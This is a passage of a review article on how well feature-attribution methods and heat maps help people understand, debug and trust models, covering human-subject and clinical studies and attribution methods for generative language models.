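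Explanations that are easy to understand may encourage people to read too much into them. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants understood what was stated in the explanations but had trouble recognising what the explanations left open. They were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from feature importance, which they understood well, than from descriptions of a model's architecture, which they found harder.

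### Data scientists misread the tools too

Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent these mistakes. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists who used one of two tools. One tool displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each column of a table. The other computed SHAP values for a model made of decision trees. Both models used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

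The researchers first watched 11 data scientists work with data that contained deliberate faults. For example, they had changed the age to 38 for 10% of the people with high incomes, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants questioned this. One noticed the jump and didn't know its cause, but said it "makes sense" because the explanation clearly showed it. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

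Many of them also overlooked that the charts had different axis ranges, so they misjudged how much each column had contributed to a prediction.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. For the charts that explained a single prediction, only 5.6% accurately described what the score axis measured. Another 16.4% gave a partly accurate answer, 23.4% repeated the axis title, and 54.6% didn't understand it. This last group often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the correct labels.

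About half of the participants saw charts whose column names had been rearranged so that the least important columns appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and about as willing to deploy the model. One participant wrote of a rearranged SHAP chart that a college education, full-time work, marriage and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". This plausible story came from the participant's knowledge of the world, not from the model.

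People with more experience of machine learning read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. They also tended to have less confidence in the explanations and the model, but these correlations were weak (−0.17 and −0.27), although Kaur and colleagues call them strong. But one participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in a rearranged chart.

Participants who used the additive model answered more questions correctly and reported less mental effort than those who used SHAP. The tools had different charts and explained different models, so the study can't separate the effect of the chart from the effect of the model.

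### Which errors a better display reduces

Better displays mainly help people judge the size of a score. Bars can remove the effect of word length, and using the same scale for every text would stop a weak score from looking like a strong one. But every display still influences how people read the text. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (2026) reports that people perceived more bias in news statements when software highlighted the biased wording, and less when it showed a bar. These displays marked biased language, not relevance scores, but the result resembles the lower ratings Schuff and colleagues found with bars.

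Recent studies also suggest that many people don't find highlighted words very useful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers of medical documents rated words highlighted by attention at about 3 out of 5 at best, and the ratings depended on the visual style and the type of article. They rated the model's predicted probability above 4. These ratings don't measure whether people understood the scores or made better decisions.

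The vast majority of participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) judged word highlighting negatively as an explanation of why a system classified a review as fake. Some suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why those words mattered. A note could remind people that the output depended on a darkly highlighted word. But relevance scores don't show why a word mattered, so a note explaining why needs another source and its own test of faithfulness.

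Jacovi and Goldberg propose changing the procedure so that readers are right to take the highlighted words as evidence for the answer. The model first answers from the full text. A selector then picks some words to highlight, and the software checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. The model may still have relied on words that the selector left out.

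## Do relevance scores help people judge or correct a model?

Relevance scores have helped people in some experiments, but they usually add little when people already have the model's prediction and a confidence score. Clinicians often rate heat maps as clear and useful, yet diagnose about as accurately without them.

An experiment on this question has to compare people who see the scores with people who see everything else the software shows. A comparison with people who have no AI isn't enough, because the prediction alone may account for any improvement. Jin and colleagues made both comparisons with 35 neurosurgeons, who graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons worked first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with the prediction and a heat map made with SmoothGrad. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically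 impactful?*, a systematic review of 51 studies, report the results:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and a heat map | 88.5% |

Seeing the model's prediction raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Adding the heat map raised it by another 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, even though they saw the map last, when any practice effect would also have raised their accuracy. When the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

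The middle row is needed to tell how much of the six-point gain came from the map. Ud Din and colleagues count the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive effect of explanations on diagnosis, so their total of 23 positive results out of 34 overstates what explanations add to predictions.

### Predicting the model and naming the object

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs after seeing its explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested it by showing people LRP maps from an image classifier. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) reports that the maps improved people's understanding of the model but gave them only limited help in predicting its output for new images.

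A relevance map leaves out much of what a person needs to predict a model's output on a new input. If the map highlights the rails under a train, the person learns that the rails affected the model's output for that photograph. To predict the output for a photograph of empty rails, the person also has to know whether rails alone are enough to produce the same output, which the map doesn't show.

A less demanding task is to work out which object a map is about. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues gave 200 people this task in *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), using models that match images with text. A user types a word, and an attribution method highlights the parts of the image that the model matches to it. These maps often highlight the wrong thing. For example, the word "sheep" can highlight one of the animals in a photograph of a horse and a dog.

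The reason is that the model represents each word as a vector, and related words have vectors that point in similar directions. Let a and b be the vectors for "dog" and "sheep", both of length 1, and let θ be the angle between them. Then

b = cos θ · a + r

where r is the part of b at right angles to a. If the attribution method is linear in the word's vector, the maps follow the same rule:

map for "sheep" = cos θ · map for "dog" + map for r

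The average cos θ across the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes is 0.59. At that value, the map for an absent sheep contains more than half of the map for the dog. Bilgiç and colleagues propose a correction called OSP, which removes the part of a word's vector shared with related words before the software computes the map.

Each participant saw 30 maps, plus one that checked whether they were paying attention. The maps came from five attribution methods, with or without OSP, and every photograph contained at least two objects. Participants didn't know which word had produced each map. They chose one of two objects in the picture or "None of them", and rated their confidence. They then learned the right answer and rated how well the map had shown it.

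OSP significantly improved accuracy, confidence and the final rating, which the researchers call trust. Their F statistics imply that OSP accounts for about 7% of the variation in accuracy left after the effect of the attribution method, but only 2% of the corresponding variation in confidence.

These results show that people can read the corrected maps more easily, but not that the maps help anyone judge a model, because the right answer was the word the researchers had typed. A map that outlined the named object would score perfectly even if the model had used other pixels. For LeGrad, one of the five methods, OSP barely changed the result of a perturbation test on a separate set of images. The gap between the insertion and deletion results was 6.60 without OSP and 6.59 with it.

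### Deciding whether to accept a prediction

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to decide whether an image classifier had labelled a photograph correctly. Participants saw the photograph and the classifier's label and confidence, then answered yes or no. Everyone also saw a short definition of the label and three example photographs from that class.

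In the experiment, 161 people judged everyday ImageNet pictures and 159 judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Each person worked with one kind of display and answered 30 questions that counted. The network had classified a third of the pictures in the pool correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had slightly altered the remaining third to make it fail.

| Shown in addition to the confidence score | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
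|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small area of the picture that keeps the class score high. A separate program with no access to the classifier produced the map of the most noticeable object, so that map couldn't explain the classifier's decision. On ImageNet, that map did about as well as the two attribution methods, and the differences among the three weren't significant.

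On ImageNet, the nearest training images did significantly better than Grad-CAM, by about half a standard deviation. These were the three training images from the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the test image. A person could compare them with the test image and notice, for instance, that the bird in it had the wrong beak for that class.

On dog breeds, people who saw nearest images or Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people who saw only the confidence score. People who saw Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that heat maps in general lower accuracy on dogs. The task was also very hard for these participants. If they saw the three kinds of picture in equal numbers, someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than any group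 in the dog column.

Maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Software that accepted every label with a confidence of at least 0.55 and rejected the others was right 80.8% of the time. People with the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also had a map reached up to 88.8%. However, the map of the most noticeable object was among those that helped, so some of the gain may have come from directing people's eyes to the object rather than from information about the classifier.

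For dogs, the corresponding rule was right 81.1% of the time. People did worse than this both with and without heat maps, so comparing them with the AI alone can't show that the maps caused the drop, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the maps as hurting the team in that comparison.

The researchers also tested whether three common automatic measures predicted people's accuracy. Each measure compares a map with a box that people have drawn around the object, and all three correlated poorly with accuracy. Such comparisons measure plausibility, so this finding doesn't show whether tests of faithfulness, such as deletion, would predict human performance any better.

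The study covers only maps that people could read. Nguyen and colleagues also tried plain gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

### Looking for faults

A model can give the right answer for a bad reason, and developers hope that heat maps will reveal this. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the model's predictions and its relevance maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for a normal model and two faulty ones:

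| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

People who saw integrated gradients gave the same median rating to the normal model and the one that relied on the background. With the other two methods, ratings for the background model were lower but varied widely, and some people still recommended it. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected but didn't firmly reject the model.

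The maps did contain useful evidence. In a separate test, the researchers placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a network on the pictures. The network could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal present, and most attribution methods highlighted the background. A person can therefore see a map that reveals a fault and still not make the right decision.

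Participants did reject the model trained with wrong labels, but they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions rather than the maps, because they could see it was misidentifying dogs. The maps would have been a poor guide to individual wrong labels anyway. A network trained with a picture's correct label and another trained with the wrong one produced maps of that picture that looked much alike.

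### Faults that nobody has thought of

A tester who already suspects a fault can look for it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the tester has no such suspicion. The fault it studies is reliance on a spurious signal, which is something in the training data that goes with the right answer but has no real connection to it. In its example, an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture.

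The researchers built such models by adding a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To check that a model used the signal, they added it to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the chosen class. They called a model spurious if the answer switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

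The researchers then compared the maps in three situations. In the first, the picture contained the signal, so the spurious model's map should have highlighted it. The maps did this for tags and stripes but less well for the blurred background. In the second, the picture contained no signal, and the researchers checked whether the spurious model's map looked different from a normal model's map. If the two look the same, an engineer who inspects X-rays without the tag gets no warning. None of the methods reliably revealed the fault in such pictures.

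The third comparison tested for false alarms. The researchers gave a normal model pictures that contained the signal, and found that attribution maps could wrongly suggest that the model relied on it. A developer might then try to repair a fault that doesn't exist. One possible cause is that some maps tend to trace edges regardless of what the network has learned, and a printed tag has very sharp edges.

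The researchers also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They told some participants in advance which spurious signals might be present. Each participant saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the model's predictions, and rated whether they would recommend the model. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect that the model relied on a spurious signal. Among those who were warned, the researchers found evidence of a benefit only for TCAV, and only when the signal was visible. TCAV measures how much the model's output depends on a concept the user has chosen.

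People who had the warning did worse with SmoothGrad than the computer tests would suggest, since those tests found that attribution methods can highlight a known, visible signal. To give a map the best chance of showing a suspected signal, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing a picture that contains the signal and computing the scores for the class associated with it. An engineer who suspects the tag should therefore use X-rays with tags and compute the scores for the diagnosis associated with the tag.

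They contrast their findings with a well-known success, in which Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Snow is easy to see, and people know it isn't part of a wolf, so someone who sees it highlighted can recognise the problem at once. A slight blur, or a shade of grey that one X-ray machine produces, would be much harder to notice.

Once developers know about a fault, they can also use relevance scores to correct it. The 2020 paper mentions several studies that penalised relevance scores during training. For example, developers could penalise high scores on the background, so the network learns to keep them low. Someone has to mark the background first, so this method can't correct a fault that nobody has found. Low scores also don't guarantee that the model ignores the background, since an input can score zero and still affect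 the output. The developer should change the background and check that the predictions stay the same.

### Doctors with and without heat maps

Most of the medical evidence comes from small studies. Of the 51 that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 involved ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Those eight include the neurosurgery study and one by Rezaeian and colleagues, in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with the help of confidence scores, then maps of the tumour's location, then more precise maps with confidence values. The extra detail made their diagnoses less accurate than they were with the simplest AI display. It also made the display harder to understand, and trust didn't change.

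Natali and colleagues added coloured saliency maps to AI predictions for 16 orthopaedists and found no improvement in accuracy. Two other studies reported better diagnoses, but they included only four and nine clinicians, and reviewers rated both at high risk of bias.

Colours and detail may also matter. In a study of 16 clinicians by Famiglini and colleagues, maps from lower layers of the network led to higher accuracy than maps from higher layers when the software used traditional colours. So a null result for one heat map doesn't show that every design would fail.

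Results from real clinics are even rarer. Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians an AI system that looked for COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays and displayed Grad-CAM maps. According to the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, reported significantly better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres with an explainable AI system. The review's figures for both studies are for the whole system, so we can't tell from them whether the maps made a difference.

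### When the AI is wrong

A heat map would be especially valuable if it warned a doctor about a mistaken prediction. Average accuracy can hide whether it does. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and there are only two possible diagnoses. The table gives invented figures for a doctor who follows the AI in some cases and chooses the other diagnosis in the rest:

| | Without a map | With a map |
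|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions the doctor follows | 81 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| Wrong predictions the doctor rejects | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 86 | 88 |

The map improves the doctor's overall accuracy by making her more willing to follow the model, but she catches fewer of its errors. If she later uses a less accurate model, following it as readily will lower her accuracy. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for the model's correct and wrong predictions.

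Only six of the 51 reviewed studies explicitly tested safety in this sense. In one, Bergomi and colleagues deliberately included cases that the AI got wrong. Ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time across all forms of explanation, including SHAP, and the researchers took this as a sign that the clinicians accepted its advice too readily. In another, Gallée and colleagues showed six clinicians scores for visual attributes, along with typical examples from the training data. These explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

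A larger experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, had a similar result. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical attributes reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main results because people had drawn the explanations by hand. We therefore can't use it to judge how well any attribution method works, but it suggests that a better-looking map wouldn't solve the problem.

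Doctors may also fail to examine an explanation more closely when they need it most. Nagendran and colleagues tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

The two studies with positive safety results, both by Cabitza and colleagues, required clinicians to do more. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy improved, and their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of a heat map, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such displays work because people have to compare alternatives. This is plausible, but the studies are small and don't isolate that cause.

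### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

The clearest recent improvement appears in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), in which 76 dermatologists were each asked to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images. Their average accuracy was 79.9% when they saw the AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations.

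The improvement was statistically significant but small, averaging less than half an extra correct answer per dermatologist (Cohen's d of 0.29, the average change divided by its standard deviation). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The gain did not clearly vary with experience.

The explanations included words as well as locations. The researchers had trained the model on images in which dermatologists had marked the visual characteristics that separate melanomas from moles. For each new image, the software described the characteristic it was most confident about and marked where it appeared, so a dermatologist could check whether it was really there. The experiment didn't test the words and the marked regions separately, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary heat map would have helped.

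The order of the tasks is a more serious problem. Every dermatologist saw the images first with plain predictions and then again with explanations. Some may have done better just because they had a second look. Chanda and colleagues reply that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But a person can get better at a task without remembering individual images. Measuring the effect of repetition would require a group that saw the plain predictions twice.

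The result was also less clear among the 25 dermatologists whose eyes the researchers tracked with a dedicated device. Their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant. The other 51, tracked by webcam, improved from 77.8% to 81.0%.

An earlier study by Chanda's group found only a non-significant improvement. The software in that study displayed every characteristic it predicted, including uncertain ones, and the dermatologists had to rate their confidence and trust. The researchers suggest the extra information may have confused people. This fits the breast cancer study, in which more detailed displays led to worse diagnoses.

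Eye tracking showed that dermatologists examined images more closely when they disagreed with the AI. With explanations, their eyes came to rest an average of 22.7 times per image when they disagreed and 16.7 times when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2, so disagreement came with extra scrutiny even when no explanation was shown. That scrutiny would not help when the dermatologist and the AI made the same mistake, because they would then agree.

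### Liking, trust and performance

People can like an explanation, trust the model more because of it, and still make no better decisions. Ud Din and colleagues counted how often studies with dedicated measurements reported each kind of benefit:

| Outcome | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
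| Diagnosis and decisions | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The counts cover every kind of explanation, not just relevance scores, and they give a study of four people the same weight as a study of 40. They still show how much the result depends on the question. No study found that explanations lacked clinical usefulness, although that result comes largely from clinicians' own ratings. Only two of six studies found that explanations made decisions safer.

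Twenty-one of the 51 studies did not measure decisions. Karagoz and colleagues, for example, surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays highly for clarity and trust. The survey didn't test whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis.

Ratings of understanding can be wrong too. In a study of 27 ophthalmologists, participants often thought they understood the AI's output better than they did. Higher trust isn't always an improvement either, because a good explanation should lower a doctor's trust when the prediction is wrong. An increase in average trust therefore doesn't show whether explanations help doctors tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

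Evidence in favour of other explanations needs the same caution. Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see LIME maps, LRP maps or counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The counterfactual images did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. Ud Din and colleagues call this the most rigorous study in their review and include its participants in their total of 861 clinicians, but the participants weren't medical experts. These results also don't show that counterfactual images would help doctors diagnose more accurately.

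Clinicians don't always like heat maps either. Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, showed 47 neurosurgeons a frame from a video of pituitary surgery in which AI had outlined the anatomy. The surgeons rated five additions to this display on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Addition | Average satisfaction | Shows how accurate the AI is |
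|---|---|---|
| Map of the AI's certainty | 4.18 | 4.32 |
| Certainty score for each structure | 4.08 | 4.38 |
| Score for similarity to the training images | 3.80 | 4.11 |
| Nearest training images | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Saliency map | 3.62 | 3.53 |

The saliency map had the lowest average in both columns, and the surgeons didn't rank it significantly above the outlines alone. Their ratings suggest that they wanted to know whether to believe the outline, which a saliency map doesn't directly show. The displays were mock-ups with invented values, so the survey measures what surgeons think of the ideas, not how well real software works.

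The surgeons also ranked nearest training images low, although these had been the most helpful display for everyday ImageNet pictures. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the contrast shows why a developer shouldn't choose an explanation based on satisfaction ratings alone.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Few experiments changed one condition at a time, so most explanations for the mixed results rest on comparisons between studies with different people, tasks and models. The clearest pattern is that relevance maps help more when people already know the subject, so the same person may be able to use a map for one task and not for another. About half of the ImageNet classes are human-made things, many of which people use every day. A person who knows what a teapot looks like can check a highlighted spout, but learns little from seeing a terrier's ears highlighted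 if they can't tell it apart from another breed of terrier.

Expertise doesn't make a map useful if it marks the wrong place. Gulum and colleagues showed maps for prostate MRI scans to ten radiologists, who rated them poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the maps located lesions inaccurately. A companion study found that such maps did not improve lesion detection. The radiologists had no way to tell whether a map that missed the lesion was misrepresenting the model or correctly showing that the model relied on something else.

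Explanations may also work better when they show people what to check as well as where to look. Hamm and colleagues gave seven radiologists an interactive system for prostate MRI that explained its predictions with medical concepts. The radiologists understood and trusted the system, and scored the scans more accurately. Ud Din and colleagues contrast this with Gulum's results and conclude that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. The difference could have other causes, since there were so few radiologists and the systems differed, but it is consistent with the dermatology result.

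For finding faults, the evidence favours starting with a suspicion rather than opening a heat map and waiting for something odd to stand out, as many users do. Those users will probably miss faults that are faint, absent from the chosen picture or unfamiliar. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a particular signal can choose pictures that contain it, look at the map, and then remove the signal to see whether the prediction changes. The map helps with the search, but the removal test determines whether the model used the signal.

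## What does a score mean when a language model writes an answer?

A classifier that reads a film review returns one set of class scores, but a language model writes an answer through a series of predictions. It predicts a token, adds it to the text and uses the longer text to predict the next one. An answer of 200 tokens therefore comes from 200 predictions, so a relevance score has no single output to explain. The question "why did the model write this?" can refer to any one of the predictions or to all of them together.

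### Each token is an output and then an input

If x is the prompt and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each token that a language model writes is first an output and then an input to every later prediction. An attribution method can be right to give the model's own earlier tokens high scores, because later predictions depend on them.

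Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". Integrated gradients can produce three different maps of this one translation:

| Question | What can receive a score | What the map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which words helped the model predict "noir"? | The prompt and "Le chien est" | Mostly "Le chien est" |
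| Which words of the prompt helped it predict "noir", given the French already written? | The prompt | Mostly "black" |
| Which words of the prompt led to the whole translation? | The prompt | One score per English word for the whole French sentence |

All three maps can be correct. The words "Le chien est" make an adjective likely, and "black" determines which adjective.

Nguyen argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone states which question they answer. He proposes an "Attribution Contract", which records five choices:

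- the number that the scores explain, such as the probability of a token
- what stays fixed while the method computes the scores
- the output in question, such as a token, a sentence or the whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the features that can receive scores

Sarpong and Commey's checklist already includes the target score and the input nodes. Nguyen adds a third item, what stays fixed. This matters more when a language model writes an answer, because what stays fixed can include part of that answer.

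A fixed part of the input keeps its actual value while the method moves everything else from the baseline. In the earlier function x₁ · x₂ + x₁ at (2, 3), let x₁ stand for the prompt and x₂ for the answer so far. If both start from zero, integrated gradients gives them scores of 5 and 3. If x₂ stays at 3, the function becomes 4x₁, and x₁ gets the whole 8. The model uses the prompt the same way in both cases, but the second score measures what the prompt adds when the answer so far is already in place.

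The generation process matters because some models don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several stages. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", a user can ask which words of the prompt led to "Paris", or at which stage the answer became "Paris" rather than another capital. To answer the second question, a tester has to disturb a stage and let the model finish, because removing words from the prompt can't show when the answer was settled.

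### How much relevance goes to the model's own words?

Nguyen tested OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, on 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public set of factual questions. He computed integrated gradients for each token of the answers, which had at most 16 tokens. Ignoring signs, the relevance was divided like this:

| Part of the input | Average share |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens of the chat | 36% |
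| The model's own earlier tokens | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt (standing instructions) | 10% |

Much of the 36% went to the first token in the text, an attention sink like those in BERT. The shares could be very different for a long answer, because the model's own words soon outnumber the words in the question.

When a language model writes an answer, a relevance map shows only what helped predict the next token. Someone who sees most of the relevance on the model's own words may still conclude that the prompt hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. He imagines a developer whose model has put a false claim into a summary. The map for the false word highlights the preceding words of the summary and very little of the source document, so the developer concludes that the document didn't cause the error and tries to repair the way the model generates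 text. To find out whether a passage in the document led to the error, the developer should keep the summary up to that word fixed and score only the document.

Hiding the model's own words in the first map is no substitute for keeping those words fixed and recomputing the scores. When Nguyen recomputed the scores this way, the new ranking of the prompt's tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the two rankings shared an average of 56% of their top five tokens.

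Keeping the answer fixed can also hide part of the prompt's influence, because the prompt acts through the words already written. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", "noir" is masculine because "chien" is masculine, and the model wrote "chien" because the prompt contains "dog". If the prompt said "cow" instead, the correct translation would be "La vache est noire". But with "Le chien est" fixed, "dog" may score near zero for "noir", since "chien" already supplies the gender. As Nguyen notes, such scores add up only to what the prompt contributes given the earlier words. To measure the total effect of "dog", a user has to change it and let the model write the whole translation again.

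The ranking also depends on which number represents the target token. Nguyen compared the token's raw score, its probability and the logarithm of its probability, and the resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.62. At any single point, the slopes of the probability and its logarithm rank the inputs identically, because the two always rise and fall together. Their rankings differ under integrated gradients because the method averages slopes along a path, and using the probability gives more weight to the points where the token is already likely.

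### Scores that do not add up

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. As integrated gradients moves the input from the baseline to its actual value, the router may switch experts, which can make the output jump.

Suppose a model uses expert A, which returns x, until x = 0.5, where it switches to expert B, which returns x + 1. The output rises by 2 between x = 0 and x = 1. But the slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, so integrated gradients gives a score of 1 and leaves out the jump, no matter how many steps it uses.

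Nguyen measured the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output, as a percentage of that change. These are the medians for 60 questions:

| Steps | Router chooses again at each step | Router keeps its original choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Keeping the router's choice of experts fixed reduced the gap for all 60 questions at 50 steps and for 57 of them at 200 steps. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in smaller trials. In the small example, keeping expert B throughout makes the score of 1 complete, because the output then rises only from 1 to 2. But that score describes a model that never switches experts, so it leaves out the effect of the switch.

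On Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model, the gap mostly shrank as Nguyen added steps, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show the cause.

The ranking can still be useful when the gap is large. On OLMoE, it did better than random orders for 91% of the generated tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test, and the size of the gap was only weakly related to these results. A user who needs the scores to account for the whole output should still check the sum, since integrated gradients is not reliably complete on this kind of model. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes completeness, so, as Nguyen points out, it doesn't apply to the method here, but that is no reason to trust the scores more.

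### Scores for sentences and documents

Token scores also become too numerous to read. A 3,000-word document and a 200-word answer form 600,000 pairs of input and output words. So researchers often score whole sentences or documents and explain a complete answer at once.

ContextCite, a method from 2024, gives one score to each source in the context. According to Nguyen, the method explains the probability of the complete response. Another method, CAGE, also scores earlier parts of the answer, because its developers argue that an explanation is incomplete if it leaves out how one generated token influences another.

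*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called MExGen, which scores every sentence, splits only the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mix of sentences and smaller units. For a document with 40 sentences of 20 words each, removing every word in turn would take 800 runs of the model. Removing each sentence in turn takes 40 runs. Splitting the top three into words leaves 37 sentences and 60 words, which take another 97 runs, for a total of 137. The reader sees details only where they are likely to matter, but the method can miss an important word in a sentence with a low overall score.

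MExGen can compute the scores by removing one unit at a time or by using C-LIME or L-SHAP, variants of LIME and Shapley values that require less computation. All of these methods need a number to explain. If the user can obtain probabilities, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. Otherwise, it has the model answer again from the altered text and measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

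Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is asked where Beyoncé was born and originally answers "She was born and raised in Houston". When the altered text lacks the birthplace, the model replies that the answer isn't in the context, and the reply's similarity to the original answer is 0.01. When the text keeps "Born in Houston" but lacks "and raised" and the words about her rise to fame, the model replies "She was born in Houston", and the similarity is 0.4. That reply answers the question just as well, so a text-based score can reflect changes in wording that a user doesn't care about.

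The two versions also measure different things. Using probabilities keeps the original answer fixed, while comparing texts lets the model write a new one. Nguyen warns against confusing the two when testing scores. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, rankings from the two versions had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58.

To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the text, and measured how much the output changed. They tested eight combinations of model and dataset, covering summaries and questions about a passage. MExGen did better than PartitionSHAP, an existing method for long texts, in seven of the eight. On questions answered by Llama-3-8B, L-SHAP scored 57.0, simple removal 54.9 and PartitionSHAP 38.5.

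They also showed highlighted texts and summaries to 88 machine-learning practitioners. About 57% thought scores based on text similarity explained the summary better, and 35% chose scores based on probabilities. In the removal tests, however, the probability-based scores performed most reliably across different measures of change. The survey measured plausibility, because participants couldn't see what the summary depended on.

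### Scores without access to the model

Companies that sell access to language models often return only text. MExGen's text comparison works with text alone, but it requires many model runs for each explanation. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents ESCI, a method meant to avoid those runs.

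ESCI first queries the language model about 20,000 times to collect prompts and responses. It then trains a network to distinguish parts of prompts and responses that belong together from mismatched parts. A second network learns to select only the prompt sentences that fit a given sentence of the response. This second network can score a new prompt without running the language model again. The paper's version of LIME used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI needs fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

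To test ESCI, Rezaee and colleagues asked models to write short biographies from lists of facts. For a sentence in the biography, each method selected the facts that had supposedly led to it. The model then wrote again with only those facts, and again with only the others. Other software judged how strongly each new text implied the original sentence. The table shows the first result minus the second, so higher numbers are better:

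| What selected the facts | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |
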